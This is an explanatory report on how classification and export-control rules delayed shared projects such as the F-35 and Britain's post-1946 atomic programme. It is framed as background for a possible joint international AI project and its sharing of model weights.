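# How secrecy and technology-transfer restrictions slow multinational projects, and what they would do to a joint AI project

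## How can secrecy slow a project that several countries share?

Governments often share the cost and work of developing expensive technology, as they do with the F-35 fighter aircraft, the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion reactor in southern France. Sharing the work requires technology transfer, which means passing equipment, software, data or know-how to another country or its nationals. Much of that knowledge has military or commercial value, and the partners' laws limit what foreigners may see. A partner may therefore wait months for a drawing it needs, or never get it. A joint AI project, in which several governments would own or oversee the development of advanced AI models, would face the same difficulty, above all in sharing model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves).

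### Classification and export control

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people it has approved. The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do. The government first vets anyone who needs to read such material, typically checking their criminal record, debts and foreign ties. If nothing serious turns up, it grants a security clearance, a finding that the person may see classified information up to a given level. Another government need not accept that clearance unless the two have agreed to recognize each other's, an arrangement called clearance reciprocity.

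Export controls cover much more than classified material. These laws require government permission before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. Permission for a particular transfer is called an export licence. Under American law, even briefing a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"). Other countries have export controls too, but American rules have mattered most in past shared projects because so much of the technology is American.

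Those rules come in two main sets. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), often called the "dual-use" rules because they cover technology with both civilian and military uses. The EAR also cover purely civilian goods and some military items that do not warrant ITAR treatment, according to *General Information* from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security.

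ITAR is much stricter than the EAR. Under ITAR, an exporter needs the State Department's approval for every transfer, even to a close ally, unless a specific exemption applies, whereas only a relatively small share of exports under the EAR requires an application. ITAR also continues to cover a part on the Munitions List after someone builds it into a product that is not on the list, according to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The EAR generally cover a foreign-made product only if its controlled American content exceeds a set minimum, or if it derives directly from certain American technology. A British official told Moore, Ito and colleagues that the Eurofighter Typhoon, a European aircraft, contained some 2,000 ITAR-controlled items (*Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime*, 2011).

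Commerce licences also involve less paperwork. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), Commerce charges no application fee, does not require a purchase order in advance and issues licences for four years by default. One exception lets exporters send many items to NATO members and other close allies without a licence.

### One drawing, several permissions

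Suppose an American engineer has a drawing of a fighter's fuel pump, and a British partner firm needs it to design the pipes that connect to the pump. The drawing counts as "technical data" under the eCFR's *Technical data*, which covers the blueprints, plans and instructions needed to design, make, repair or modify a military item. It excludes published material and the general principles that universities teach.

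If the engineer's company is unsure whether the pump is on the Munitions List, it can ask the State Department for a ruling under the procedure in the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*. Officials must give a preliminary response within ten working days. The eCFR sets no firm deadline for the final answer, but after 45 days the company may ask in writing for faster treatment.

The company must also be registered with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that handles these cases. Its British partner cannot apply instead, because foreign firms may hold only a few kinds of approval, such as permission to pass on what they have already received. The partner must therefore rely on the company to make the case for sharing the drawing.

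Under the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, the American company must apply for a licence on form DSP-5 to export an unclassified drawing. It also needs a licence to describe the drawing over the telephone, and before a factory visit it must send the Directorate details of what it plans to discuss. A classified drawing requires a different form, the DSP-85, and a non-transfer certificate signed by the applicant, the recipient, the end user and the foreign government. After approval, the company may send the classified drawing only under the Defense Department's industrial security rules.

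None of this lets the British firm manufacture the pump or the American engineer teach it how. The companies need a manufacturing licence agreement or a technical assistance agreement for that, and under *ITAR Part 124* neither can take effect without the Directorate's written approval. Drawings sent under an approved agreement need no separate licence, which suits a long project. But the approval covers only particular parties and purposes. The British firm needs new written permission to show the drawing to an Italian subcontractor, and may need it to show the drawing to one of its own employees who is a national of a third country. If the American engineer revises the drawing, the exemption for repeat copies covers the new version only if the changes are editorial. The State Department can suspend or revoke any of these approvals without notice.

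A drawing of a civilian pump might be exported under the EAR without a licence application. If an export needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives officials 90 calendar days to decide the case or refer it to the President. Other departments have 30 days to comment, and a department that sends no recommendation in that time counts as having no objection. In a statute on the government's govinfo site, Congress urges Commerce to finish most cases within 30 days. A case can take longer than 90 days, because the limit excludes time officials spend waiting for more information from the applicant, checking the recipient or consulting another government. Third-country employees are less of a problem under the EAR, because a Commerce licence for a firm generally covers its permanent foreign staff too.

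### Five ways to lose time

Moore and colleagues, of Cranfield University in England, gathered evidence from nine industry staff and seven British government representatives with experience of the F-35, whose prime contractor is the American company Lockheed Martin. All but one spoke anonymously, and they spoke from memory, with no licence records to check their accounts against. Their accounts are still unusually specific about what takes up the time.

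Secrecy slows a shared project mostly by making firms wait for approval. Interviewees generally said an F-35 request took six to nine months. One firm that wanted to hold workshops with its suppliers was still waiting for a licence amendment after 14 to 16 months, while American officials asked who would attend and why more American firms were not coming. Another firm lost a supplier to a fire and decided to wait for it to rebuild, because that seemed better than asking Washington to approve a replacement.

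A partner that cannot get a result may have to do the work again. Britain did so after 1946, when Congress cut off its access to the atomic programme that British scientists had helped to build. Nobody in the F-35 interviews described duplication on that scale. The satellite industry has a milder form of it. An American supplier told the Bureau of Industry and Security that European customers, afraid of ITAR, ask local firms to design similar products.

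A partner that is denied technical information can sometimes design around what it doesn't know. In one F-35 case, an American firm had modified a component, and the British firm that had to build equipment around it was not allowed to know how it had been changed. The British engineers succeeded with extra design work, but they had trouble testing the complete unit and eventually shipped the whole system to the United States for testing and back.

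Restrictions can also keep the best-qualified people off the job. One British firm employed people of 53 nationalities and had to list them all for ITAR, although it said British law barred it from asking job applicants about nationality. Another put staff from certain countries on other projects because it assumed they would not be approved.

Partners also bargain over access, and sometimes threaten to leave. Britain spent three years drawing up more than 500 requirements for the 2006 agreement on F-35 production and support. Lord Drayson, a defence minister, made clear that he was prepared to pull out without an agreement on source code, the human-readable form of software that an owner needs to inspect or change it. Three years of talks need not delay a project by three years, because engineers can often keep working while ministers negotiate.

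### Late answers, refusals and requests that nobody makes

One British company interviewed about the F-35 had never had a licensing request refused, but it still lost efficiency because it could not be sure of an answer until it arrived. More licensing staff or firmer deadlines would have helped this company, but they would not have changed which requests Washington refused, because a refusal is a policy decision. Another British firm proposed a technology for the aircraft, but Lockheed told it that Washington would not approve it, and the firm took less valuable work instead.

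When companies avoid exporting because they fear a future refusal, they leave no application on file, so the effect is harder to trace. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 3,780 organisations in the American space industry, and 336 said they had avoided exports subject to ITAR, while 201 said they had avoided exports subject to the EAR. Some were probably mistaken about the rules. Of the 201 that avoided the EAR, 27 mentioned ITAR when they explained why. One large company declined to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite products because it found the rules too hard to decipher, although the customer maintained that the magnets were not controlled.

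A British industry representative told Moore and colleagues that in many cases ITAR might account for only 5 per cent of the problem and panic for the other 95. The figures aren't literal, and the fear is sometimes reasonable. A firm that has watched a partner wait 16 months for permission to hold a workshop has good reason to plan around the next request.

### The case for secrecy

People who defend these restrictions point out that nobody can take knowledge back. A government can revoke a licence or stop sending spare parts to a partner that becomes unreliable, but the partner's engineers will still know what they have learned. On this view, a licensing office is right to be slow and suspicious, because officials can reverse a mistaken refusal after a delay of some months but cannot reverse a mistaken approval.

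Defenders of technology-transfer restrictions can point to cases such as the 1996 failure of a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, took part in a review of the failure, although the companies had no licence to give that help. Their report probably led China to the fault in its launcher, according to a Defense Department investigation that the Bureau of Industry and Security cites.

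Sharing secrets with a friendly country still carries risk. The partner may have weaker protection against spies, its companies may have suppliers and staff from other countries, and each new holder of a secret is another place from which it can leak. This is why the foreign government must sign the certificate and why the rules forbid passing a drawing to a third country. An official told Moore and colleagues that European partners were likewise reluctant to share information about their Meteor and ASRAAM missiles with the United States.

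The British interviewees largely accepted that sensitive technology needs protection, but thought the controls covered too much. One from industry would have limited them to the 10 or 15 most sensitive technologies. A government representative argued that treating everything as vital makes it more likely that something truly sensitive will slip through, which should concern even someone who cares only about secrecy.

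### Why the delay is hard to measure

The delay caused by secrecy can't be measured directly, because no group of countries has built the same aircraft both with and without it. Large military projects run late for many reasons. Interviewees often conceded to Moore and colleagues that they could not tell ITAR's effects from the ordinary trouble of working with American firms on something complicated. British companies had to send their requests through an American one, which made it even harder to tell who was causing a delay. One British company suspected that its American partner had cited security to cover a business decision about who would write certain software. A government interviewee said that the process in European projects could be slower and more complicated than the American one.

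The researchers asked interviewees to rate, from 1 to 10, their agreement that American requirements generated major delays. Industry answers covered the whole range and averaged 6.0, while government representatives averaged 5.3. Both averages are milder than the spoken complaints. One interviewee's rough guess was that ITAR added 30 per cent to the unit cost of the F-35.

To judge how much secrecy delayed a project, one has to know what information the holder withheld, what the partner did instead, how long that took, and what else was delaying the project. In the most expensive delay described in the F-35 interviews, a British firm without full information designed a piece of equipment to what it thought was the requirement. Tests showed problems, new specifications followed, and the firm redesigned it. The interviewee blamed ITAR for an extra year of work and tens of millions of dollars,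 but also called the redesign normal for new equipment. Secrecy may have caused only part of the extra year, because the interview doesn't make clear whether that figure excludes the time any redesign would have taken.

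## What did Britain lose when the United States closed its atomic programme in 1946?

The effects of restricting information are easier to judge in Britain's post-war atomic programme than in the F-35, because the United States cut off most of the information on a known date and Britain then built the missing parts itself. The McMahon Act, an American law passed in 1946, made the cut and ended a partnership that Britain had once led.

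### What Britain contributed and what it expected

In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could make a bomb. By September 1941 Britain had become the first state to decide to acquire one, according to historian Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Within a year the American programme had outgrown theirs, and British ministers were asking to join.

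British scientists joined the American atomic programme under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Some worked on uranium separation in New York and California, and others designed reactors in Montreal. Four members of the British mission became group leaders at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. But the Americans kept British scientists out of the factories that made plutonium, which left a gap in Britain's knowledge that mattered later.

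In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in a private note that "full collaboration", military and commercial, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". After Roosevelt's death American officials could not find their copy, apparently because someone had thought the British code name "Tube Alloys" referred to naval guns and misfiled it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a further promise of "full and effective cooperation".

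These promises were weakest on the knowledge Britain most needed. According to a State Department memorandum by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the Quebec Agreement provided for full exchange in scientific research but left the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. It also let the President decide what industrial benefits Britain would receive after the war. Truman read the 1945 promise just as narrowly, telling Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, in April 1946 that it covered basic science and did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a plutonium plant.

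Truman had therefore refused the most valuable information more than three months before the McMahon Act became law. Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, also describes American reluctance in 1945 and 1946, and suspects that Washington was using atomic cooperation to strengthen its post-war position. After the Act passed, a president could no longer reverse Truman's refusal without Congress.

### What the McMahon Act prohibited

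Senator Brien McMahon introduced his bill in December 1945 to settle a domestic argument about whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. The U.S. Congress passed it as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. The act also created a new category of secret information called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and using that material to generate power. This data was secret from the start, whoever produced it, unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm, whereas most classified information becomes secret only when an official decides to restrict it.

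Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Disclosure with intent to give a foreign nation an advantage carried up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The Act made no exception for allies, so an American engineer who passed reactor drawings to a British friend to help Britain risked 20 years in prison.

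The Act also barred any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. An international agreement could override the ban only if the Senate approved it as a treaty or Congress approved it after the Act had passed. The wartime agreements met neither condition. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

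### Why Congress passed it, and what its authors knew

McMahon's original bill offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, told McMahon's committee that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information to Soviet agents. The bill's section headed "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information". Many members also believed that the bomb depended on an American secret that a strict enough law could protect. Helen Gahagan Douglas, the bill's sponsor in the House, disagreed and argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

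McMahon's committee wrote the law without having seen the wartime agreements, as McMahon said publicly in 1952. Churchill read his statement to Parliament two years later (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1954). Churchill added that McMahon had gone further in private, telling him on seeing the Quebec Agreement, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." According to a later answer in Hansard, they spoke at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952.

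McMahon's remark needs some caution, because Churchill repeated it after McMahon had died and used it to blame Attlee for the loss of cooperation. Attlee replied that informing the Senate had been the Truman administration's responsibility. A British official who negotiated with Washington from 1946 onwards doubted that disclosure would have changed the outcome, because too many in Congress regarded atomic energy as an American possession. He said this in *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH.

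Events in 1947 support him. Congress's atomic energy committee learned that year that the Quebec Agreement required British consent before the United States used the bomb, and that Britain was receiving half the uranium shipped from the Belgian Congo. After consulting the committee, the administration set out to remove the British veto and recover the uranium. Congress did not loosen the Act for another seven years.

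### Twelve years of partial exchange

The Act came into force on 1 January 1947. A week later a small group of British ministers secretly decided to make an atomic bomb. Ernest Titterton, the last British government scientist at Los Alamos, left on 12 April.

The Americans reopened talks late that year because they were short of uranium, while Britain was getting ore faster than it could use it. Four of the five American aims that Arneson lists concerned uranium. The deal of January 1948 was a "modus vivendi", a working arrangement without the standing of a treaty. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the British veto, and the United States afterwards received most of the available ore. In return, Britain could exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Arneson concedes that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, and attributes this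 to one of those laws, the McMahon Act.

After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a merger of the American and British programmes looked possible for a few months. The Americans offered to make some of their bombs available if Britain ended its own programme. British ministers refused to depend on another country for such a weapon. They proposed a full exchange of information instead, with American bombs stored in Britain under British control. That would have given Britain nuclear weapons well before its own target of late 1952. Several powerful Americans opposed the plan, and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended the talks in February 1950.

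Britain tested its own bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. Congress rewrote the Act in August 1954, but the new version still banned exchanging restricted data with other nations except as one section allowed (text from the legal database CaseMine). The Royal Air Force learned the size, weight and fittings of American bombs so that its aircraft could carry them, but not how to build them. Brown sees few practical benefits for Britain in the change.

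Substantial cooperation resumed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. Congress amended the McMahon Act again in June 1958. On 3 July, nearly twelve years after Truman signed the Act, the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allows them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

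### What Britain kept and what it had to rebuild

Britain kept what its scientists had learned at first hand. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of the British bomb, and his team followed the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki as closely as they could. They still had to produce the explosive parts and assemble a working weapon, and Penney found that he needed nearly 500 staff, not the 220 he had first requested. The Montreal team brought home a reactor design and a chemical process for separating plutonium from used fuel, and had tried the process on 20 milligrams. Britain and the United States never stopped cooperating on intelligence and uranium supply.

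The British knew less about large-scale plutonium production, because they had not worked inside the American plants. Their engineers first assumed that they would cool the reactors with water, as the Americans did at Hanford in Washington state. But a sudden loss of water could cause a meltdown, and crowded Britain had few sites remote enough for such a reactor. They turned to helium, but its main source was the United States, which under the McMahon Act would not supply it for weapons work, so they settled on air.

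The two reactors, at Windscale on the Cumberland coast, started up in October 1950 and June 1951. They made less plutonium than planned because of faulty design calculations. Penney had enough for the 1952 test partly because improvements to the bomb had cut the plutonium it needed by 15 per cent.

A visit in 1948 gives some idea of how useful American experience was. Walter Zinn, an American reactor physicist, came to Britain and passed on crucial information about the Wigner effect, the damage that radiation does to a reactor's graphite. British engineers then had to change the layout of graphite blocks they were already machining. If Zinn had come two years later, they might have had to correct a finished reactor.

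Britain had less American work to draw on for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb, because the decisive American work came after the 1946 break. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, a month after Britain's first atomic test. British ministers approved a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and Britain's first fully successful test came in November 1957, five years after the American test. No British technical observers watched the American tests of March 1954, though Hansard records that, with American agreement, an RAF aircraft collected data near one explosion some hours afterwards.

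### The cost in years and money

Britain spent £44 million on building nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953, but only part of that spending resulted from its exclusion from the American programme. Ministers had approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the Act, and the military chiefs recommended acquiring atomic weapons in July 1946. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, thought that the decision to make a bomb had "emerged" from general assumptions about Britain's place as a great power. On that evidence, Britain would have built most of these plants even with American help, though probably faster and with fewer mistakes.

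Some of the spending is more closely linked to the Act. The Act stopped exports of the uranium oxide that an existing British plant needed, and Britain built a new uranium works at Springfields, in Lancashire, for £5.5 million. It spent another £14 million on a plant at Capenhurst to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, a method British scientists had helped to develop in New York.

The time lost is harder to estimate. Windscale's first reactor started just under five years after ministers approved the project. During the war, British planners had estimated that a plutonium reactor built without American help would take up to five years, so working alone took about as long as they had expected. American drawings would have shortened that, but nobody can say by how much, because other problems were also slowing the programme. Post-war Britain was short of money, and a coal shortage shut factories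 in early 1947. Officials took six months to find Penney's team a new site, and then the air force refused to give up the airfield they had chosen. In 1949 Britain cancelled a reactor for lack of uranium.

The five-year lag between the American and British hydrogen bombs is no better a measure of what Britain lost, because Britain did not decide to build one until 20 months after the American test. Brown concludes that such diplomatic disagreements can last a decade even between allies acting in moderately good faith.

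### Wasted effort or a useful education

The argument that exclusion wasted allied effort rests partly on the fact that the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain did. The Act had failed to preserve the American monopoly while it was still holding back an ally. The negotiator interviewed by WGBH called the idea of keeping a monopoly "patently wrong". The two allies also spent a decade paying for much of the same research. When they compared their weapons work after 1958, the negotiator said, the British had kept up in basic science, and in some respects had gone ahead, but were "miles behind" in engineering.

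Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building Britain's production plants, took a more cheerful view of the Act. He said it would make the British think for themselves, and to some extent it did. They designed Windscale to suit British conditions, and by 1958 the country had reactors, an enrichment plant and a hydrogen bomb of its own. Not all of this was due to the Act, since the plutonium separation process, which recovered uranium that the Hanford method left as waste, came out of the wartime work in Montreal. The habit of thinking for themselves could also be unhelpful. When the Americans finally shared a submarine reactor design, the Admiralty altered it to try to improve it, which caused some delay and achieved less than it had hoped.

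Britain's atomic bomb was not enough to win back access to American nuclear information. After the 1952 test, one American congressman compared an exchange with Britain to trading "a horse for a rabbit". The hydrogen bomb made a better impression, but it arrived within weeks of Sputnik, and the two effects are hard to separate. In January 1958 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and long an opponent of sharing, proposed letting the President share nuclear information with allies that contributed substantially to American defence. By then Britain had its own weapons and had hosted American bombers for a decade. British competence probably made the 1958 agreement broader and more equal than it would otherwise have been. This doesn't show that exclusion was good for Britain, which might have learned as much, and sooner, inside a joint programme.

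### What the United States gained and lost

After the break, the United States had most of the uranium and no British veto over its bombs. It also kept its knowledge of plutonium production out of Britain, which the Pentagon considered insecure and within easy reach of Soviet attack. The spy cases made the worry about security reasonable, although the Act came too late to protect what spies had taken during the war.

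In exchange, the United States lost influence over the British programme. By 1949 Washington wanted Britain to stop making bombs, but it had spent three years giving the British reasons not to rely on American supply. The United States also went without British research until 1958, when American weapons scientists found some of it useful. Secrecy also made it harder to defend the bases in Britain that American bombers had used since 1948. The British did not know the American plan for an air war, which, as Brown points out, severely limited their ability to prepare for a Soviet response.

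## Why did F-35 partners fight over software and source code?

Britain was outside the American atomic programme after 1946, but it was the leading foreign partner in the F-35 project. It had promised about $2 billion and had officials working in the project office, yet it could not obtain the aircraft's source code.

### What the partners' money bought

The United States developed the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, with eight other countries. Each joined at one of three levels, according to how much it contributed to development. Britain contributed $2.06 billion and was the only Level I partner. Italy ($1.03 billion) and the Netherlands ($800 million) joined at Level II. Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada joined at Level III, contributing between $100 million and $175 million each. These figures come from *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the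 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Together the eight partner countries promised $4.5 billion, about 14 per cent of the expected development cost. They did not have to help pay for cost increases, so their share had fallen to about 11 per cent by the time of GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006).

In return they got staff positions in the project office, access to project data, earlier delivery than ordinary foreign customers and a chance for their companies to compete for contracts. Britain had ten people in the office and a say in the aircraft's requirements, while a Level III partner had one person and no direct vote on them. Rank made less difference to data access, since staff from every partner country could use most of the project's unclassified database, though some of it was open only to Americans. GAO's list of what the partners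 received does not mention source code.

### What a country needs to run its own fighter

The partners who complained about "technology transfer" wanted several different things, the most sensitive of which was the source code. It ran to about 8 million lines (The Aviationist, *F-35 JSF not an open source platform*, 2009), and Joel Johnson, an analyst at the consultancy Teal Group, said it controlled everything from weapons to radar to the way the aircraft flies (Reuters, *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code*). A country with the code, and engineers who understood it, could check and change how its aircraft behaved, instead of having to ask the Americans for changes and trust their account of what the software does. The American case for refusing is that Russia or China could learn many of the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses from a copy (Hunt, 2025, *Access denied?*).

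The aircraft also carries files of threat data, which describe the radars and missiles it may meet so that its sensors can recognise them. A country that can write these files can prepare its aircraft for its own region without changing the source code. If another government writes them, that government decides how soon a new threat is added.

Maintenance data lets a country repair its aircraft at home. Several partners told GAO that they needed this data early to plan their own repair facilities, but American law protected the stealth technology that their mechanics would have to maintain. A British official told Moore and colleagues at Cranfield University that Britain would never send an F-35 to the United States for servicing, because of the delay, the fuel and the need for tanker aircraft. Even a country with all the manuals needs spare parts, and Hunt notes that the United States still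 controls the system that manages F-35 spares worldwide.

A country may also want to fit its own weapons. Britain wanted the F-35 to carry Meteor, a European air-to-air missile made by MBDA. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the House of Commons Defence Committee, told Moore and colleagues that MBDA would need access to source code to do this properly, and that failing to do so would effectively end the European missile industry. A British official expected Washington to refuse and instead ask for Meteor's software so that Americans could do the work, which would have required Britain and its European partners to hand over their own secrets.

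Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, summed up all these demands as "operational sovereignty", meaning that Britain should be free to modify, fly and maintain the aircraft as it chose, "without recourse to others". Some of his officials used the term more narrowly. One told Moore and colleagues that Britain had to be able to use the aircraft where and when it needed to, but might not mind if Americans did the upgrades. The US could meet that narrower demand without releasing any source code, but could hardly meet Drayson's that way.

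### The ultimatum of 2006

In March 2006 the partners were negotiating an agreement on producing, supporting and improving the aircraft. Drayson told Congress on 14 March that he would not sign it unless Britain got the information and technology it needed to judge the aircraft "fit to fight". Rear Admiral Raydon Gates, head of the Australian defence staff in Washington, said that Australia, too, would not join the next phase without guaranteed access.

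Lockheed Martin thought the dispute was more emotional than factual. Tom Burbage, who ran its F-35 programme, said no partner could name a company that had struggled to do its assigned work because of technology-transfer restrictions, though he admitted that licensing was cumbersome (FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*). He added that Britain would not receive aircraft until 2014 and that the United States did not release technology that far in advance. Both Burbage and Drayson could have been right, because Burbage was talking about building the aircraft, while Drayson was worried about what Britain could do with it afterwards.

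On 26 May, President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, agreed that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft so that Britain "retains operational sovereignty", according to the White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006). American officials told reporters that the British could now adapt the aircraft without calling in American technicians, as AFP reported in *Bush, Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006). The statement itself did not go that far. It did not mention source code, it committed both governments to protecting sensitive technology, and it left the details for later.

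Working out the details took the rest of the year. In December the Commons Defence Committee urged the government not to sign without the guarantees. If Britain had not received them by the end of the year, the committee wanted the defence ministry to put most of its effort and money into a "Plan B", an alternative aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that Britain had by then spent at least £560 million on the project.

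Drayson signed on 12 December, saying he had received "the necessary assurances". Australia, Canada and the Netherlands had also signed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, U.K. sign next stage Joint Strike Fighter agreement*. For most of the other partners, the obstacle was securing work for their factories. Flight International reported that Turkey was ready to sign after securing a package worth $4.2 billion, while Norway held out for a better offer.

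Britain obtained a separate agreement with the United States in addition to the one with all the partners. An official told Moore and colleagues that Britain considered this separate agreement "morally, if not legally, binding" and brought it up during disputes.

### Why Britain still needed licences

After the Bush–Blair statement, Flight International predicted that Lockheed would still need an export licence for any technology it sent to Britain, and that an agreement between the governments would at most guarantee approval. American export law applies to each transfer, and a joint statement does not amend it. The exporter still had to describe the item, name the recipients and wait for the State Department's decision. The rules could be applied very literally. A British official told Moore and colleagues that Canada once borrowed an F-35 for an exhibition, and Washington required a new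 licence when a closed bridge forced a change of route.

Sharing classified technology also had to comply with the National Disclosure Policy, the American rules on which military secrets each foreign country may receive. If a request went beyond what the Air Force could approve for the F-35, a committee drawn from the State Department, the armed services and other agencies had to grant an exception. The committee aimed to agree within 10 days. If a member objected, it allowed up to 20 more days for negotiation, after which its chairman could decide. GAO found that the committee had granted six exceptions for the F-35 by January 2006. One British official told the Cranfield researchers that people could often work around ITAR problems, but that the disclosure policy was a "hard line".

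The rules also affected the aircraft's design. Flight International reported during the development phase that the United States had altered the versions it would sell to partners. Jon Schreiber, who ran the project's international side, said that the differences had little effect in combat and that the disclosure policy prevented him from saying what they were. Hunt wrote in 2025 that nobody had ever indicated that export F-35s were downgraded. That claim is too strong given Schreiber's remarks, although an altered aircraft is not necessarily a worse one.

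A British-American treaty on defence trade, ratified in 2010, was supposed to reduce the need for licences. It excluded so many F-35 items that one official told Moore and colleagues it was irrelevant to the aircraft.

### The refusal of 2009

In November 2009 Schreiber told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. Instead, the United States would set up a centre, probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to update the software and send new versions to every country flying the aircraft. "Nobody's happy with it completely," he said, but he added that everybody was satisfied and understood.

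The ban covered close allies such as Australia and Israel. One observer of the project said Washington refused even Britain because it trusted the British, but not necessarily the people from other European countries who worked for them (*US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009)). According to the same article, Britain was unlikely to leave the project because it had committed too much money and political effort, and was waiting for the Senate to approve the trade treaty.

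Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to keep receiving what operational sovereignty required. But in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (2010), Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues at Cranfield said that Washington had reopened a dispute that the two leaders had settled in 2006. By Drayson's definition of operational sovereignty, the refusal is hard to reconcile with the 2006 promise. However, the leaders' statement did not promise source code, and a government that was content to have Americans make its upgrades lost nothing by the refusal.

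British companies' access to source code varied. One told Moore and colleagues that it had trouble getting the code but eventually received what it needed, if not all it wanted. Another had planned from the start to work without it, and either found complicated workarounds or let American firms do the work. A third said Washington had never given it access to the software, and feared it would not understand what the systems were doing when something failed. One official thought Britain should have an exit strategy in case the assurances proved worthless. Another thought Britain would never have enough operational sovereignty but was too far into the project to change course.

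### Which delays happened and which people only feared

GAO counted more than 400 export authorisations and amendments in the F-35's first phase, when rival designs were competing, and reported that officials expected more than 1,000 in the next. Lockheed's licensing staff were so busy with urgent cases that they could forecast their work only three months ahead. GAO warned that late approvals could delay important contracts or shut foreign companies out of competitions. Lockheed said it had not excluded any foreign supplier because of licensing times, though it worried it might have to. Only one partner reported actual harm. It said some of its companies had missed bid deadlines while waiting for a licence, and some American firms had not wanted the paperwork of working with them.

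GAO's second report, in 2006, described what officials were doing to speed things up. It contains no evidence from the partners about delay, because they declined to discuss technology transfer while they were negotiating. Neither report states how many months licensing added to the aircraft's schedule. The expected development cost had risen from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion by 2003, but GAO attributed the increase to changes in the scope of the work, better knowledge of costs and cuts in the number of aircraft the United States planned to buy.

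The Cranfield study is the best evidence of delays that had already happened. The researchers took each participant through a long questionnaire and encouraged them to raise other problems. The participants' companies insisted on checking their comments for sensitive information before publication. The study covered only 16 people, all chosen because they dealt closely with the American rules, so the average ratings are a rough guide.

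Company staff complained much more than officials about missing information. Asked whether American requirements had made it harder to get necessary technical data, they gave an average of 8.2 out of 10, against 5.0 for officials. A British team designing an important component could not get data on operating temperatures and margins, so it could not make the design as efficient as possible. Another firm found conditions marked "U.S. eyes only" on an item it was working on. At one meeting the hosts asked all non-Americans to leave, which left one British company with a single employee in the room.

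Some of these problems directly delayed work. A firm developing a component with an American company could not start even the preliminary work until its amended licence arrived, and then had less time to do the job. Urgent questions went into the same queue as routine ones, and production sometimes slowed while a firm waited for an answer on a technical problem.

Yet the same people got on well with the Americans they dealt with. Company staff and officials each gave an average score of only 3.0 to the statement that the rules had seriously damaged their working relations with American officials. About 35 British government staff worked at the project office, Lockheed and the test site, and they had no trouble getting clearances. Most respondents still thought American-led projects were worth joining.

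Accounts of how long a licence took differ widely. State Department review could take more than 50 days, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Controls Over the Export of Joint Strike Fighter Technology* (2006), while the British interviewees spoke of six to nine months. Both may be right, because a count that starts when the application reaches the State Department leaves out the time spent preparing it. GAO found that officials could spend up to six months discussing a draft with the applicant before the formal application went in, although this usually shortened the later review. British firms also had to wait for an American company to prepare the request.

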